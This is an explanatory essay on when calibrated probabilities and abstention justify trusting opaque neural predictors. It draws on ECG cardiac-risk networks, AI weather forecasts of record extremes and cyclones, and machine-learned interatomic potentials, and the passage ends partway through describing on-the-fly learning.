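# Calibrated uncertainty and abstention as grounds for trusting opaque scientific predictors

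## Opaque predictors, honest probabilities and the option not to answer

A scientific predictor uses measurements to estimate something that nobody has yet observed, such as tomorrow's wind, the shape of a protein or a patient's risk of dying. Some predictors are legible theories, meaning equations, mechanisms or explicit models that people can read, criticise and derive consequences from. Many of the most accurate predictors are now neural networks, whose behaviour depends on up to billions of numerical weights that a computer has adjusted to fit past data. Such a network is an opaque predictor because people can test its outputs but cannot follow how it computes them from the inputs.

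Two properties might make an opaque predictor safe to use without anyone understanding the network. One is calibration, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. The other is abstention, meaning that it gives no prediction for some inputs and leaves those cases to a fallback, such as a measurement, a physical calculation or an expert's judgement.

### A network that reads electrocardiograms

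Sudden cardiac death illustrates the problem. An implanted defibrillator can stop the abnormal heart rhythms that cause many of these deaths, but doctors must decide beforehand who should have one. Their main guide is the ejection fraction, an ultrasound measure of how much blood the left ventricle pumps with each beat, and it misses most of the people who go on to die this way. Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, trained a neural network on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from one Swedish region, linked to death certificates. They tested it on 40% of the patients, whose data they had not touched until the journal provisionally accepted the paper. The network rated 2.2% of the recordings as high-risk, and 7.0% of those were followed by sudden cardiac death within a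 year. The rate among patients with a reduced ejection fraction was 4.6%, and ejection fraction had not flagged 86.1% of the network's high-risk group.

At that stage nobody knew what the network was responding to. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the output, showed where on the waveform the signal lay but not what it was. Comparing high-risk and low-risk recordings by eye does not help much, because they differ in many ways unrelated to risk. A cardiologist whose patient has a high score and a normal ultrasound therefore cannot tell why the score is high.

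Acting on the score means surgery, and two-thirds of defibrillators implanted for a reduced ejection fraction never deliver a life-saving shock. High-risk patients who already had a defibrillator died suddenly 54.4% less often than expected, but doctors had chosen those patients for the device, so the comparison cannot establish that it prevented the deaths. In Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, Obermeyer said he would not suggest an implant based on the score alone, but would use it to choose whom to test further.

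A different ECG network was tested in a randomised trial. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024), 39 physicians received warnings about hospital patients whom the network rated at high risk of death. The trial covered 15,965 patients, and 3.6% of those in the warning group died within 90 days, against 4.3% of the others, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. So an opaque output can be worth acting on, but the trial is evidence only for actions like warnings, where a false alarm takes up some of a doctor's attention. A needless implant is more serious because it puts a patient through an operation.

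### Opacity and degrees of legibility

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of epistemic opacity for computer simulations (Doboszewski and Elder 2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*). In his sense, a simulation is opaque when it takes more relevant steps than a person can inspect and verify. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes a complication with neural networks. A network is fully transparent in a mathematical sense, because anyone with access to it can read every weight, but people lack an interpretation of the weights in terms of the heart, the protein or whatever else the network models. In a simple linear regression, by contrast, each coefficient belongs to a named variable, so a reader can see what the variable contributes.

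Predictors vary in how legible they are, and a network that infers a person's sex from a photograph of the retina is near the opaque end. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* reports 86.5% accuracy in internal tests, although clinicians know of no retinal features that distinguish the sexes. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* reports that such features remain hard to identify even with heat maps and quantitative analysis.

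The ECG network is now partly understood. Obermeyer and colleagues paired it with a second network that redrew a low-risk patient's heartbeat step by step to raise the first network's risk score. The redrawn beats showed several known signs of heart disease and one feature the researchers had not found described before, a slurred downstroke in one of the twelve ECG leads. Simple measurements of that slurring predict sudden death by themselves, and a cardiologist can learn to look for it.

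They capture only part of what the network uses, however. The *Peer Review File* (2026) for the article compares the two by the probability of ranking a randomly chosen case above a randomly chosen non-case, where guessing would score 0.5. In the version first submitted, the slurring measurements scored about 0.60 and the full network 0.84. The researchers also suggest a mechanism, in which diffuse scarring breaks up the electrical wave as it crosses the heart muscle. If that holds up, it would be the start of a theory people can understand, but for now it rests on a thought experiment and a small number of scans. Philosophers disagree about whether a good test record can substitute for such a theory.

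### Calibration on average, in a subgroup and for one case

Let f(X) be the probability that a model assigns to an event, given input X. The model is calibrated if, for every value p that it outputs, the event happens in a fraction p of the cases that receive p:

P(event | f(X) = p) = p

In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) use lung cancer to illustrate calibration. Of the patients to whom a calibrated model assigns a 30% risk, 30% should develop the disease. They also point out that calibration alone does not make a model useful. If 0.5% of a population dies suddenly each year, a model that assigns everybody a 0.5% risk is perfectly calibrated but does not help a doctor decide whom to treat. A good predictor must also separate high-risk from low-risk cases.

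Calibration on average can also hide large errors for individuals. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of illness for each of 1,000 patients, but half have a true risk of 10% and half have a true risk of 50%. About 300 will fall ill, so the model passes the calibration test even though its prediction is off by 20 percentage points for every patient.

The ECG network shows a milder version of this. The researchers sorted recordings into ten groups by predicted risk and averaged the gaps between predicted and observed death rates. According to the *Peer Review File*, the average gap was 0.1 percentage points for the whole Swedish validation sample and 2.5 points for patients with a reduced ejection fraction, whose actual death rate was 4.4%. These patients accounted for only about 2% of the recordings, so their errors barely affected the overall figure. Some of their gap is presumably due to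 chance, since each of the ten groups held fewer than 200 of their recordings. The gap still matters, because doctors consider a defibrillator most often for these patients.

Calibration is even harder to check for a single case, because one patient either dies or does not, and there is no frequency to compare with the forecast. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) compare average reliability to the average five-year survival rate for a cancer, and individual reliability to the survival rate for one particular patient, given all that is known about them. Methods that make no assumptions about how the data are distributed can guarantee average reliability but not, in general, individual reliability. Researchers therefore check calibration in as many relevant subgroups as their data allow, and beyond that they have to rely on assumptions.

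### Noise and ignorance

A probability of 50% can mean two different things. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads 50%, while someone who knows nothing about the coin may give the same figure but would revise it after watching a hundred tosses. Machine-learning researchers call uncertainty from randomness in the events themselves aleatoric (noise), and uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic (ignorance). More data of the same kind reduces ignorance but not noise.

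To show how one might measure ignorance, Kompa and colleagues resampled a set of heart-disease records 1,000 times, fitted a simple model to each resampled set, and measured how much each patient's predicted risk varied. Two patients had similar average risks, 55% and 65%, but the standard deviation was 7.6 percentage points for one and 15.3 for the other. Kompa and colleagues would ask for more information about the patient with the wider spread before deciding anything.

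A model needs different detectors to abstain on ambiguous inputs and on unfamiliar ones. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, distinguish ambiguity rejection, where a model abstains on inputs close to the boundary between two answers, from novelty rejection, where it abstains on inputs far from its training data. They cite a medical system that withholds predictions for patients younger than those in the training set. A network can output 99% for such a patient, so a rule based only on the stated probability would accept the prediction.

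What counts as noise also depends on which measurements are available. In the Swedish data, the annual rate of sudden death was 6.4% for patients with a high-risk ECG and a normal or unknown ejection fraction, and 10.7% for those with a high-risk ECG and a low ejection fraction. The ejection fraction, measured by ultrasound, added information that the network had not extracted from the ECG. When a predictor abstains, taking a new kind of measurement can therefore help even where more training data of the old kind would not.

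### Distribution shift

Calibration is always relative to a set of cases, and models are often used on different ones. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and it takes several forms.

The inputs may change while their relation to the outcome stays the same, a situation called covariate shift. The retinal network learned from photographs in UK Biobank, a large health study. When its developers tested it on 252 photographs from a specialist eye centre, accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes and 69.4% for eyes with disease of the fovea, the central part of the retina. Diseased eyes were presumably less common in the training data.

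In label shift, the frequency of the outcome changes, but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. About 0.5% of the Swedish ECGs preceded a sudden death within a year. The figure was 1.6% in a Taiwanese hospital sample because of how many cases and controls the researchers had included. If nothing else had differed, Bayes' theorem would multiply every patient's odds by about 3.2, and a prediction of 5% in Sweden should become about 15% in Taiwan. But the *Peer Review File* reports that the uncorrected predictions matched the Taiwanese outcomes fairly well. Either the patients' ECGs differed too, since real shifts usually combine more than one type, or the sample was too small to reveal the error.

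The relation between input and outcome may also change. Obermeyer and colleagues applied the network to patients in San Diego, where the recorded outcome was a dangerous heart rhythm rather than death. At the same predicted risk, American patients were six times as likely as Swedish ones to have such a rhythm in their records. Record-keeping probably explains much of the difference, since American hospitals have strong financial incentives to look for and record these rhythms. Even so, the relation between the input and the recorded outcome has changed, and the recorded outcome is what the model has to predict.

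This last form is the hardest to guard against because the inputs can look ordinary. Fisch and colleagues note that a change in the inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy. A detector of unusual inputs will miss a changed relation and will flag harmless changes in the inputs.

### Selective prediction

A selective predictor has two parts: a model that gives answers, and a selection rule that decides for each input whether to release the answer or abstain. The usual rule computes a confidence score and releases the answer when the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the error rate among the released answers, provided that the score really does rank likely errors below likely successes, and it also lowers the share of cases answered. (The machine-learning literature calls this share "coverage". Statisticians use the same word for the share of prediction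 intervals that contain the true value, which is another quantity altogether.)

Out of a hundred cases, a calibrated model might be 99% confident in its answers to 60, 95% confident in 25 and 60% confident in 15. If it answers all of them, it will make 7.85 errors on average. If it abstains on the 15 least certain cases, the average error rate among its answers falls to 2.2%. Answering only the 60 most certain cases lowers the rate to 1%, but it leaves 40 cases to somebody else.

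Abstaining on every doubtful case can withhold useful information. Fisch and colleagues consider a patient whose risk of lung cancer really is 30%. The answer "no cancer" would be wrong 30% of the time, so a system designed for accuracy withholds it, and the radiologist never sees the 30% figure, which might have changed the treatment. Fisch and colleagues propose that a model should abstain when its probability is unreliable, not merely when it is far from 0 or 1. If the user can act on a probability, the model should report uncertainty that comes from chance in the outcome and abstain when it lacks the knowledge to estimate the probability reliably.

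### Chow's rule

When a definite answer is needed, the losses assigned to each outcome determine the threshold for answering. C. K. Chow published the optimal rule in 1970, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives its general form. Let the loss be 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and c for an abstention. For a given input, let p be the probability of the most likely answer.

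- Answering has an expected cost of 1 − p.
- Abstaining has a cost of c.

The decision on one input does not affect the loss on any other, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each input minimizes the total expected loss. That means answering when 1 − p is less than c, or equivalently when p is greater than 1 − c. When 1 − p equals c, either choice will do.

If abstention costs 0.1, the threshold is 90%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a cost of 0.2 and two possible answers, where the model should answer "yes" above 80%, "no" below 20% and abstain in between. Only the side of the threshold matters, so the model should answer "yes" at both 88% and 96%. With abstention at 0.1, the costs for the hundred cases above are as follows.

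| Cases answered | Error rate among answers | Cost of errors | Cost of abstentions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 7.85% | 7.85 | 0 | 7.85 |
| The 85 at 95% or more | 2.2% | 1.85 | 1.5 | 3.35 |
| The 60 at 99% | 1.0% | 0.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

The cost c has to include the fallback's time, money and mistakes. If an expert is wrong in 15% of referred cases, c is at least 0.15 per referral, however little the consultation costs. If some errors are worse than others, the expected loss of the best answer replaces 1 − p.

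When nobody can say how much loss an abstention causes, a laboratory may instead fix the highest error rate it will accept, or the smallest share of cases it wants answered. Franc and colleagues prove that all three versions of the problem have the same kind of solution, which is to answer the inputs with the lowest expected loss, up to a threshold. If the share of cases is fixed, a score with inflated values still works as long as it ranks the cases correctly. The values must also be accurate if the threshold is calculated from the losses assigned to errors and abstentions.

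Suppose the probabilities are not calibrated, and a model reports 95% confidence on a group of cases but gets only 80% of them right. With a loss of 1 for an error and 0.1 for an abstention, Chow's rule releases any answer with confidence above 90%, so it releases these. The user expects a loss of 0.05 per case but incurs 0.2, compared with 0.1 for abstaining. Over a thousand such cases, the 200 errors give a loss of 200, twice the loss from abstaining. In the table, the same overconfidence in the 25 cases at 95% would raise the middle policy's loss from 3.35 to 7.1, making it worse than answering only the 60 easiest cases. An underconfident model also incurs avoidable losses, because it hands over cases that it would have got right.

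Miscalibration does damage only when the reported and true probabilities lie on opposite sides of the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, a model that reports 99% and is right 92% of the time should still answer. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows more generally that errors in the estimated probabilities can make the rule suboptimal.

The case for abstention therefore depends on calibration where the model is used. Fisch and colleagues cite evidence that models that are well calibrated on familiar data can lose much of that calibration when the data change. A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere cannot assume that the model's threshold will suit its own patients. It needs to check the threshold against their outcomes, which take at least a year to collect if the model predicts one-year risk of death.

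### Where the confidence comes from

Several techniques produce uncertainty estimates that a selection rule can use. An ensemble makes several predictions for the same case, from different models or starting conditions, and uses their spread as a measure of uncertainty. A learned confidence score is an extra output trained to estimate the size of the model's error. Conformal prediction uses errors on held-out cases to build a set or interval that contains the true value at a chosen average rate, as long as the new and held-out cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that differ from the training data. A Bayesian posterior gives the probabilities of hypotheses or parameter values after a prior is updated with data, and its spread shows how much uncertainty remains, assuming that one of the hypotheses considered is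 true.

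## Weather forecasts beyond the historical record

Weather forecasting tests an opaque predictor's probabilities more often than any other science, because the outcome of every forecast is known within days. The established method, numerical weather prediction, is based on a theory that people can understand. It solves the equations of atmospheric motion on a grid, one short time step after another. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the leading physics-based system. Its products include HRES, a single high-resolution forecast, and an ensemble of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. AI weather models replace the equations with a neural network. Most learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather. The network predicts the state of the atmosphere six or twelve hours ahead, then uses that prediction as its next input.

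AI models now match or beat physics-based models on most average scores, but their performance on extremes is more contested. In *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 journal articles and found broad agreement that AI models better predict temperature extremes and tropical cyclone tracks. The evidence on heavy rain was mixed, and physics-based models tended to predict the intensity of events better. They concluded that physics-based models still have the advantage for record-breaking weather. However, their review covered only work already published in journals, and several analyses from October 2026 reached a different result.

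### How a network produces an ensemble

Early AI weather models such as GraphCast gave a single forecast. They were trained to minimise squared error, which pushes a network towards the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm could pass either north or south of a city, the average shows two weak storms instead of one strong one.

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, generates separate possible futures instead. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) describe it in *GenCast* as a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. It starts from random noise and refines it in repeated passes, guided by the two most recent states of the atmosphere, until it has a plausible weather map for 12 hours later. Thirty such steps make a 15-day forecast, and starting again from fresh noise gives another member of the ensemble. GenCast scored better than ECMWF's ensemble on 97.4%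 of the 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time (how far ahead the forecast reaches) that its developers tested.

WeatherNext 2 is faster because it needs only one pass through the network per step. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. At each step the program draws 32 random numbers and feeds them into layers throughout the network. The same 32 numbers act on every location, so a new draw changes the whole map in a coherent way. Google DeepMind trained four such networks separately, and each produces a quarter of the ensemble's forecasts. The random numbers are meant to represent noise, and the differences between the four networks are meant to represent ignorance.

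Disagreement between networks, which chemists also use to estimate error, can reveal only some of the gaps in what the networks have learned. All four networks were trained on the same historical record. If that record lacks a certain kind of storm, the networks will not necessarily disagree when forecasting one.

### Checking an ensemble

The standard overall measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For an ensemble with members x₁ to x_N and an observed value y, it is

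CRPS = (1/N) Σᵢ |xᵢ − y| − (1/2N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The first term is the average distance between the members and the outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between members, so an ensemble gets some credit for spread. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the lowest average score by giving the true probabilities.

Take two three-member ensembles for tomorrow's temperature, both centred on 38 °C:

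| Members | CRPS if 38 °C occurs | CRPS if 41 °C occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5, 38 and 38.5 °C | 0.11 | 2.78 |
| 36, 38 and 40 °C | 0.44 | 2.11 |

The narrow ensemble scores better than the wide one when their shared centre is right, but worse when the temperature reaches 41 °C. If these were the only two outcomes, the wide ensemble would have the better average score whenever 41 °C happened more than a third of the time. An error measure based only on the centre would give both ensembles the same score.

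A second check divides the typical spread of the ensemble by the typical error of its mean. Well-calibrated ensembles have a ratio close to 1. If the spread is usually 1 °C and the error usually 1.5 °C, the ratio is 0.67 and the ensemble is overconfident.

Neither measure is very informative about rare events. For these, forecasters can compare the number of events observed with the number implied by the forecast probabilities. Suppose an ensemble gives a 2% chance of a heat record on each of 1,000 occasions, which implies 20 records. If 30 occur, the ratio of observed to forecast events is 1.5, and the probabilities were too low. A ratio of 1 does not prove calibration, since errors in opposite directions can cancel.

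Errors of this size change decisions. Price and colleagues describe a rule, similar to Chow's, of preparing for an event when its probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss from being unprepared. If relief supplies cost a twentieth of the damage they would prevent, the threshold is 5%. An ensemble with a ratio of 1.5 may give 4% when the true probability is nearer 6%, so planners following the forecast would not send supplies that the rule calls for.

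### Removing strong storms from the training data

The most controlled test of an AI weather model outside its experience is an experiment on tropical cyclones. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, used FourCastNet, a model cheap enough to train many times over. They prepared five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015:

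- the full data;
- the data without any sample in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which removes roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5 and a quarter of the samples;
- a set of the same reduced size that kept the strong storms and lost other samples at random;
- a set without strong storms in the Western Pacific;
- a set without strong storms in the North Atlantic.

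The researchers trained five networks on each of the five training sets, using different random starting weights for each network. They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Each network forecast every storm from 51 slightly different estimates of the initial weather, which gave 255 forecasts per storm for each training set.

In 2023, for example, Hurricane Lee's winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours, and its central pressure fell below 970 hPa, the threshold for a Category 5 storm in ERA5. (Lower pressure means a stronger storm.) Nearly all the forecasts from the networks trained on full data also passed that threshold, about a day late. Every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first, and none fell below 980 hPa in five days. Networks trained with random samples removed did about as well as those trained on full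 data, so the smaller training set can't explain the difference.

The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began with a cyclone already stronger than any in the tropical training data, these networks weakened it towards the range of intensities in that data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues wrote in a summary of the work that the model will "confidently predict mild conditions when a catastrophe is approaching".

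None of the usual grounds for abstaining would have caught this failure. The members agreed on whether Lee would weaken at first. A detector of unusual inputs would have found little unusual in the forecasts that began a day before each storm became severe, because the storm still looked like ones in the training data and the forecast then stayed close to familiar values. The networks trained without strong storms did as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks, so past performance would not have revealed the problem. A check against physics would not have singled them out either, because neither they nor the successful networks reproduced the known balance between wind and pressure near the centre of a cyclone.

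The networks that lacked strong storms in only one ocean did much better. They forecast that every test storm in that ocean would intensify, and many of the forecasts fell well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong storms there performed about as well as those trained on everything. The networks needed examples of strong storms with the same mechanism somewhere in the data. Storms outside the tropics could not substitute for tropical cyclones, although the reduced data contained plenty with pressure just as low. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water, so the relation between wind and pressure differs.

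FourCastNet is an older model, and its ensemble came from perturbing a network trained to give a single forecast. Price and colleagues found that a GraphCast ensemble made in a similar way was consistently overconfident even in ordinary weather. Sun and colleagues expect their result to hold for newer models because those models learn in much the same way, but they tested only FourCastNet.

Networks trained to produce ensembles still have trouble with strong cyclones, even those that resemble cyclones in their training data. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three of these networks with ECMWF's ensemble on 178 storms. In 2025, WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability density to the storm's true position for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. But WeatherNext 2 and GenCast both underestimated peak winds, and their ensembles were not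 fully calibrated. The training data may be partly responsible, since ERA5 also underestimates tropical cyclone winds.

### Record heat, cold and wind

Category 5 cyclones are rare, so other researchers studied local weather records, which are broken somewhere in the world every day. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) took the highest and lowest values in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for each grid cell and calendar month. They counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020 alone. They compared the physics-based model HRES with the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, all of which give a single forecast rather than an ensemble.

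Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES across all weather in 2020, but HRES was better on record-breaking events at almost every lead time, especially in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme the ones they did forecast would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if each location had a soft upper limit. The same happened in 2018. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

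An independent study supports the same conclusion. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) reports that FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather predict temperatures that are too low almost exclusively in their hottest predictions. Their training data centre on a climate 25 to 30 years older than the one they forecast, and their predictions appear to be biased towards that older climate.

### Selecting events after the outcome

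Zhang and colleagues measured most of these errors only in cases where a record was broken. Statisticians call the problem this creates the forecaster's dilemma.

Suppose that on 100 similar days the temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and that the local record is 40 °C. The best possible forecast of the average is 38 °C every day, and its errors cancel out over the 100 days. About 16 of the days break the record, with an average temperature of 41 °C, so on those days alone the forecast is 3 °C too cold. On the 2 or so days above 42 °C, it is too cold by about 4.7 °C. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that an error that grows with the margin of the record can therefore come from a perfect forecast of the average. If only the record days were scored, a forecaster who predicted 41 °C every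 day would look excellent despite 84 false alarms.

This weakens the evidence for a soft limit but does not fully explain why HRES did better. If HRES forecasts were random draws from the same distribution, they would also average 38 °C on the record days, and their scatter would make their squared errors larger than those of the constant forecast. HRES must have used better information about those days, or the AI models fell short of the true average, or HRES forecast extremes too often and selecting only record days hid its false alarms.

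There is good evidence that HRES over-forecasts heat records. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the first author of the original study, examined forecasts for 2022. HRES forecast about 1.5 heat records for every one that occurred. It missed 47% of the records, and 65% of its record forecasts were false alarms. Aurora, an AI model from Microsoft, missed 73%, but only 29% of its record forecasts were false alarms. HRES ranks first on a score that ignores false alarms, but the AI models do better at longer lead times when false alarms are penalised three times as heavily as misses of the same size. For cold and wind, however, HRES forecast about as many records as occurred, so over-forecasting cannot be the full explanation there.

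Another way to address the problem is to convert each single forecast into a probability distribution by the same statistical method and then score the distributions. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, did this for 2020 and found that GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings, including at the thresholds for records. The conversion used the same data as the test, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contain. A forecaster who had to correct them in advance would get less information from them.

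Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection by repeating their comparison on occasions when the forecast, rather than the observation, exceeded the record, and HRES still performed better. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the analysis on a coarser grid, the ranking for temperature reversed depending on which reconstruction of the weather they treated as the truth. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records whichever reconstruction they used.

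### Ensembles tested on records

Scoring probabilities on every occasion, whether or not a record is broken, avoids the dilemma. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) did this in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* for land temperatures in 2022, with forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. They used the same record period as Zhang and colleagues and checked the forecasts against ECMWF's operational analysis, its best estimate of the weather at the moment each HRES forecast starts.

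| Ensemble | Observed records per forecast record, three days ahead | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 0.97 | 9–17% |
| GenCast | 0.94–0.96 | 11–21% |
| ECMWF's physics-based ensemble | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| The same, after statistical correction | 0.72 | 9–16% |

The AI ensembles were nearly calibrated for the frequency of record heat, while the physics-based one was overconfident. The physics-based ensemble's spread was only 65% to 70% of its typical error at short lead times and about 88% at five days. During the European heatwave of July 2022, the temperature in London on the 19th was higher than every member of the physics-based ensemble had forecast 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles still gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value. Weather services usually correct their raw ensembles statistically, but the simple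 correction that Wessel and colleagues tried went too far and produced too many forecasts of records.

The last column of the table needs careful reading because it again covers events selected by their outcome. With a perfectly calibrated 50-member ensemble, the truth would exceed every member about 2% of the time overall, but more often among record-breaking events.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested how four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, perform further beyond the historical record. They tested the ensembles on 2022, with records from 1979 to 2021. They raised the threshold beyond the record in steps, measured in standard deviations of the local monthly extremes. Their main score was a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of the distribution beyond the threshold.

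Two days ahead, the AI ensembles improved on ECMWF's physics-based ensemble by 18% to 34% at the heat record itself and by 55% to 62% at two standard deviations beyond it. For cold records the gain was 34% to 41%, and it mostly persisted further beyond the record. The gains for wind were smaller and less persistent. Three of the four AI systems beat ECMWF's ensemble by 16% to 19% at the record, but the small GenCast was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2 and one other system were about 5% worse than ECMWF's ensemble.

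The large gains for deep heat records are weaker evidence of skill at forecasting disasters than they seem. Only 28 observations in the year were deep heat records, and several of those may come from neighbouring grid cells in the same heatwave. ECMWF's ensemble forecast such events about eight times as often as they occurred, so an AI system could score much better just by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 observations, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. For deep cold records, however, all four AI systems did better than the ensemble on the events that occurred.

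### How far the test data decide the result

The physics-based ensemble forecast too few heat records in one study and far too many deep ones in the other, but the studies used different grids, record periods and depths. Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with ECMWF's operational analysis, whereas Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly used ERA5.

The operational analysis and ERA5 reconstruct the same year but often disagree about its extremes. Wessel and colleagues counted 795,818 record-breaking cases in the operational analysis and 622,799 in ERA5, with only 317,268 appearing in both. A model tends to do well against the data it was trained on. WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, which Google had fine-tuned on the operational analysis, clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when that analysis served as the truth, but lost some of the comparisons of record probabilities when ERA5 did. A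 version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern.

Thermometers are a more independent check. At 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles again gave better probabilities for record heat than the physics-based ensemble, by 7% to 19% at three to three and a half days ahead. But 50% to 52% of the station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics-based one. The ensembles presumably missed some of these records because a grid cell averages temperature over an area, while a thermometer measures it at one point. Someone deciding whether to open a cooling centre needs the temperature at a particular place, which near-perfect calibration on a grid does not provide.

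Some of the record temperatures may also have been within the range of the networks' training data. Wessel and colleagues counted any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum as a record, but the version of WeatherNext 2 that made the 2022 forecasts had trained on data up to the end of 2021, and Google fine-tuned the operational GenCast on data up to the start of each year it forecast. A hot day in 2022 could therefore count as a record even if the network had trained on a hotter day in 2019. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by extending their record period to 2021. The small GenCast, whose training ended in 2018, still beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records when forecasts were scored against ERA5, so recent training data cannot explain the whole advantage.

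Both studies also cover only 2022. A single year contains many thousands of broken records but far fewer separate heatwaves, and one large event can decide the result for a region.

### Local records and unfamiliar events

A temperature can be outside the local historical range without being outside a network's training distribution. For example, 41 °C can be unprecedented in one grid cell and common in another a few hundred kilometres away. The training data for a global network includes such heat, and often the weather patterns that produce it. Van Velthoven and colleagues make this point about their own results, and add that an unfamiliar state of the atmosphere need not break any record.

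This distinction partly reconciles the findings. The AI ensembles did well on local heat records, most of which probably resemble heat elsewhere in the training data. FourCastNet failed when Sun and colleagues removed every strong tropical cyclone from its training data, but recovered much of its skill when the data still included examples from another ocean. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred in other regions. The review by Messori and colleagues describes an AI model that could forecast cold spells over Eurasia three to four weeks ahead, but was less skilful when the circulation pattern had few precedents in its training data.

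The reconciliation is incomplete because the studies differ in more than how novel the events were. Sun and colleagues tested a network trained to give single forecasts, on cyclone intensity. Wessel and colleagues tested networks trained to produce ensembles, on temperature, which varies smoothly and is easier to predict. Retraining GenCast or WeatherNext 2 without strong cyclones would separate the effect of training for probabilities from that of the missing examples. If the ensembles widened as a Category 5 storm approached, training for probabilities would have fixed part of the problem, but if they stayed narrow and predicted weaker storms, the missing examples would be the cause.

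A model can produce values beyond the historical record and still assign them the wrong probabilities. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) describes very large AI ensembles that generated heatwaves hotter than any observed that summer. Over nearly a third of the world's land, these heatwaves were also well outside the range of traditional forecasts. Such heat may well have been possible, but one summer is not enough evidence to tell whether the ensembles gave it the right probability.

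The distinction affects when a weather service should use a fallback. The service has to publish something every day, so abstaining in practice means relying on a physics-based model or a human forecaster. A broken local record is a poor reason to switch, since for heat in 2022 the uncorrected physics-based ensemble was the less reliable of the two. It would be better to switch when the training data contain no dynamically similar event from anywhere. For this reason, Sun and colleagues recommend comparing events with global rather than local data. They also call for early signs that an AI model is failing, which the agreement among 255 forecasts in their experiment did not provide.

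## Simulated atoms, with quantum calculation as the fallback

Chemists and materials scientists simulate matter by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms a tiny distance, and repeating this up to hundreds of thousands of times. The forces usually come from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum calculation of how electrons arrange themselves around atomic nuclei. The computing time for DFT grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the number makes each step take about eight times as long. A machine-learned interatomic potential replaces this calculation with a model that uses the elements and positions of the atoms to predict the energy and forces DFT would give. Its computing time typically grows only in proportion to the number of atoms.

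A simulation program can check a doubtful prediction before using it by running a density functional theory (DFT) calculation on the same atoms, whereas a weather service has to wait to see whether its forecast was right.

### Learning during the simulation

On-the-fly learning automates this check. Vandermause, Torrisi and colleagues (2019), in *On-the-Fly Active Learning of Interpretable Bayesian Force Fields for Atomistic Rare Events*, introduced a version called FLARE, which works as follows:

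1. The model predicts the force on every atom.
2. It estimates the uncertainty of each predicted force.
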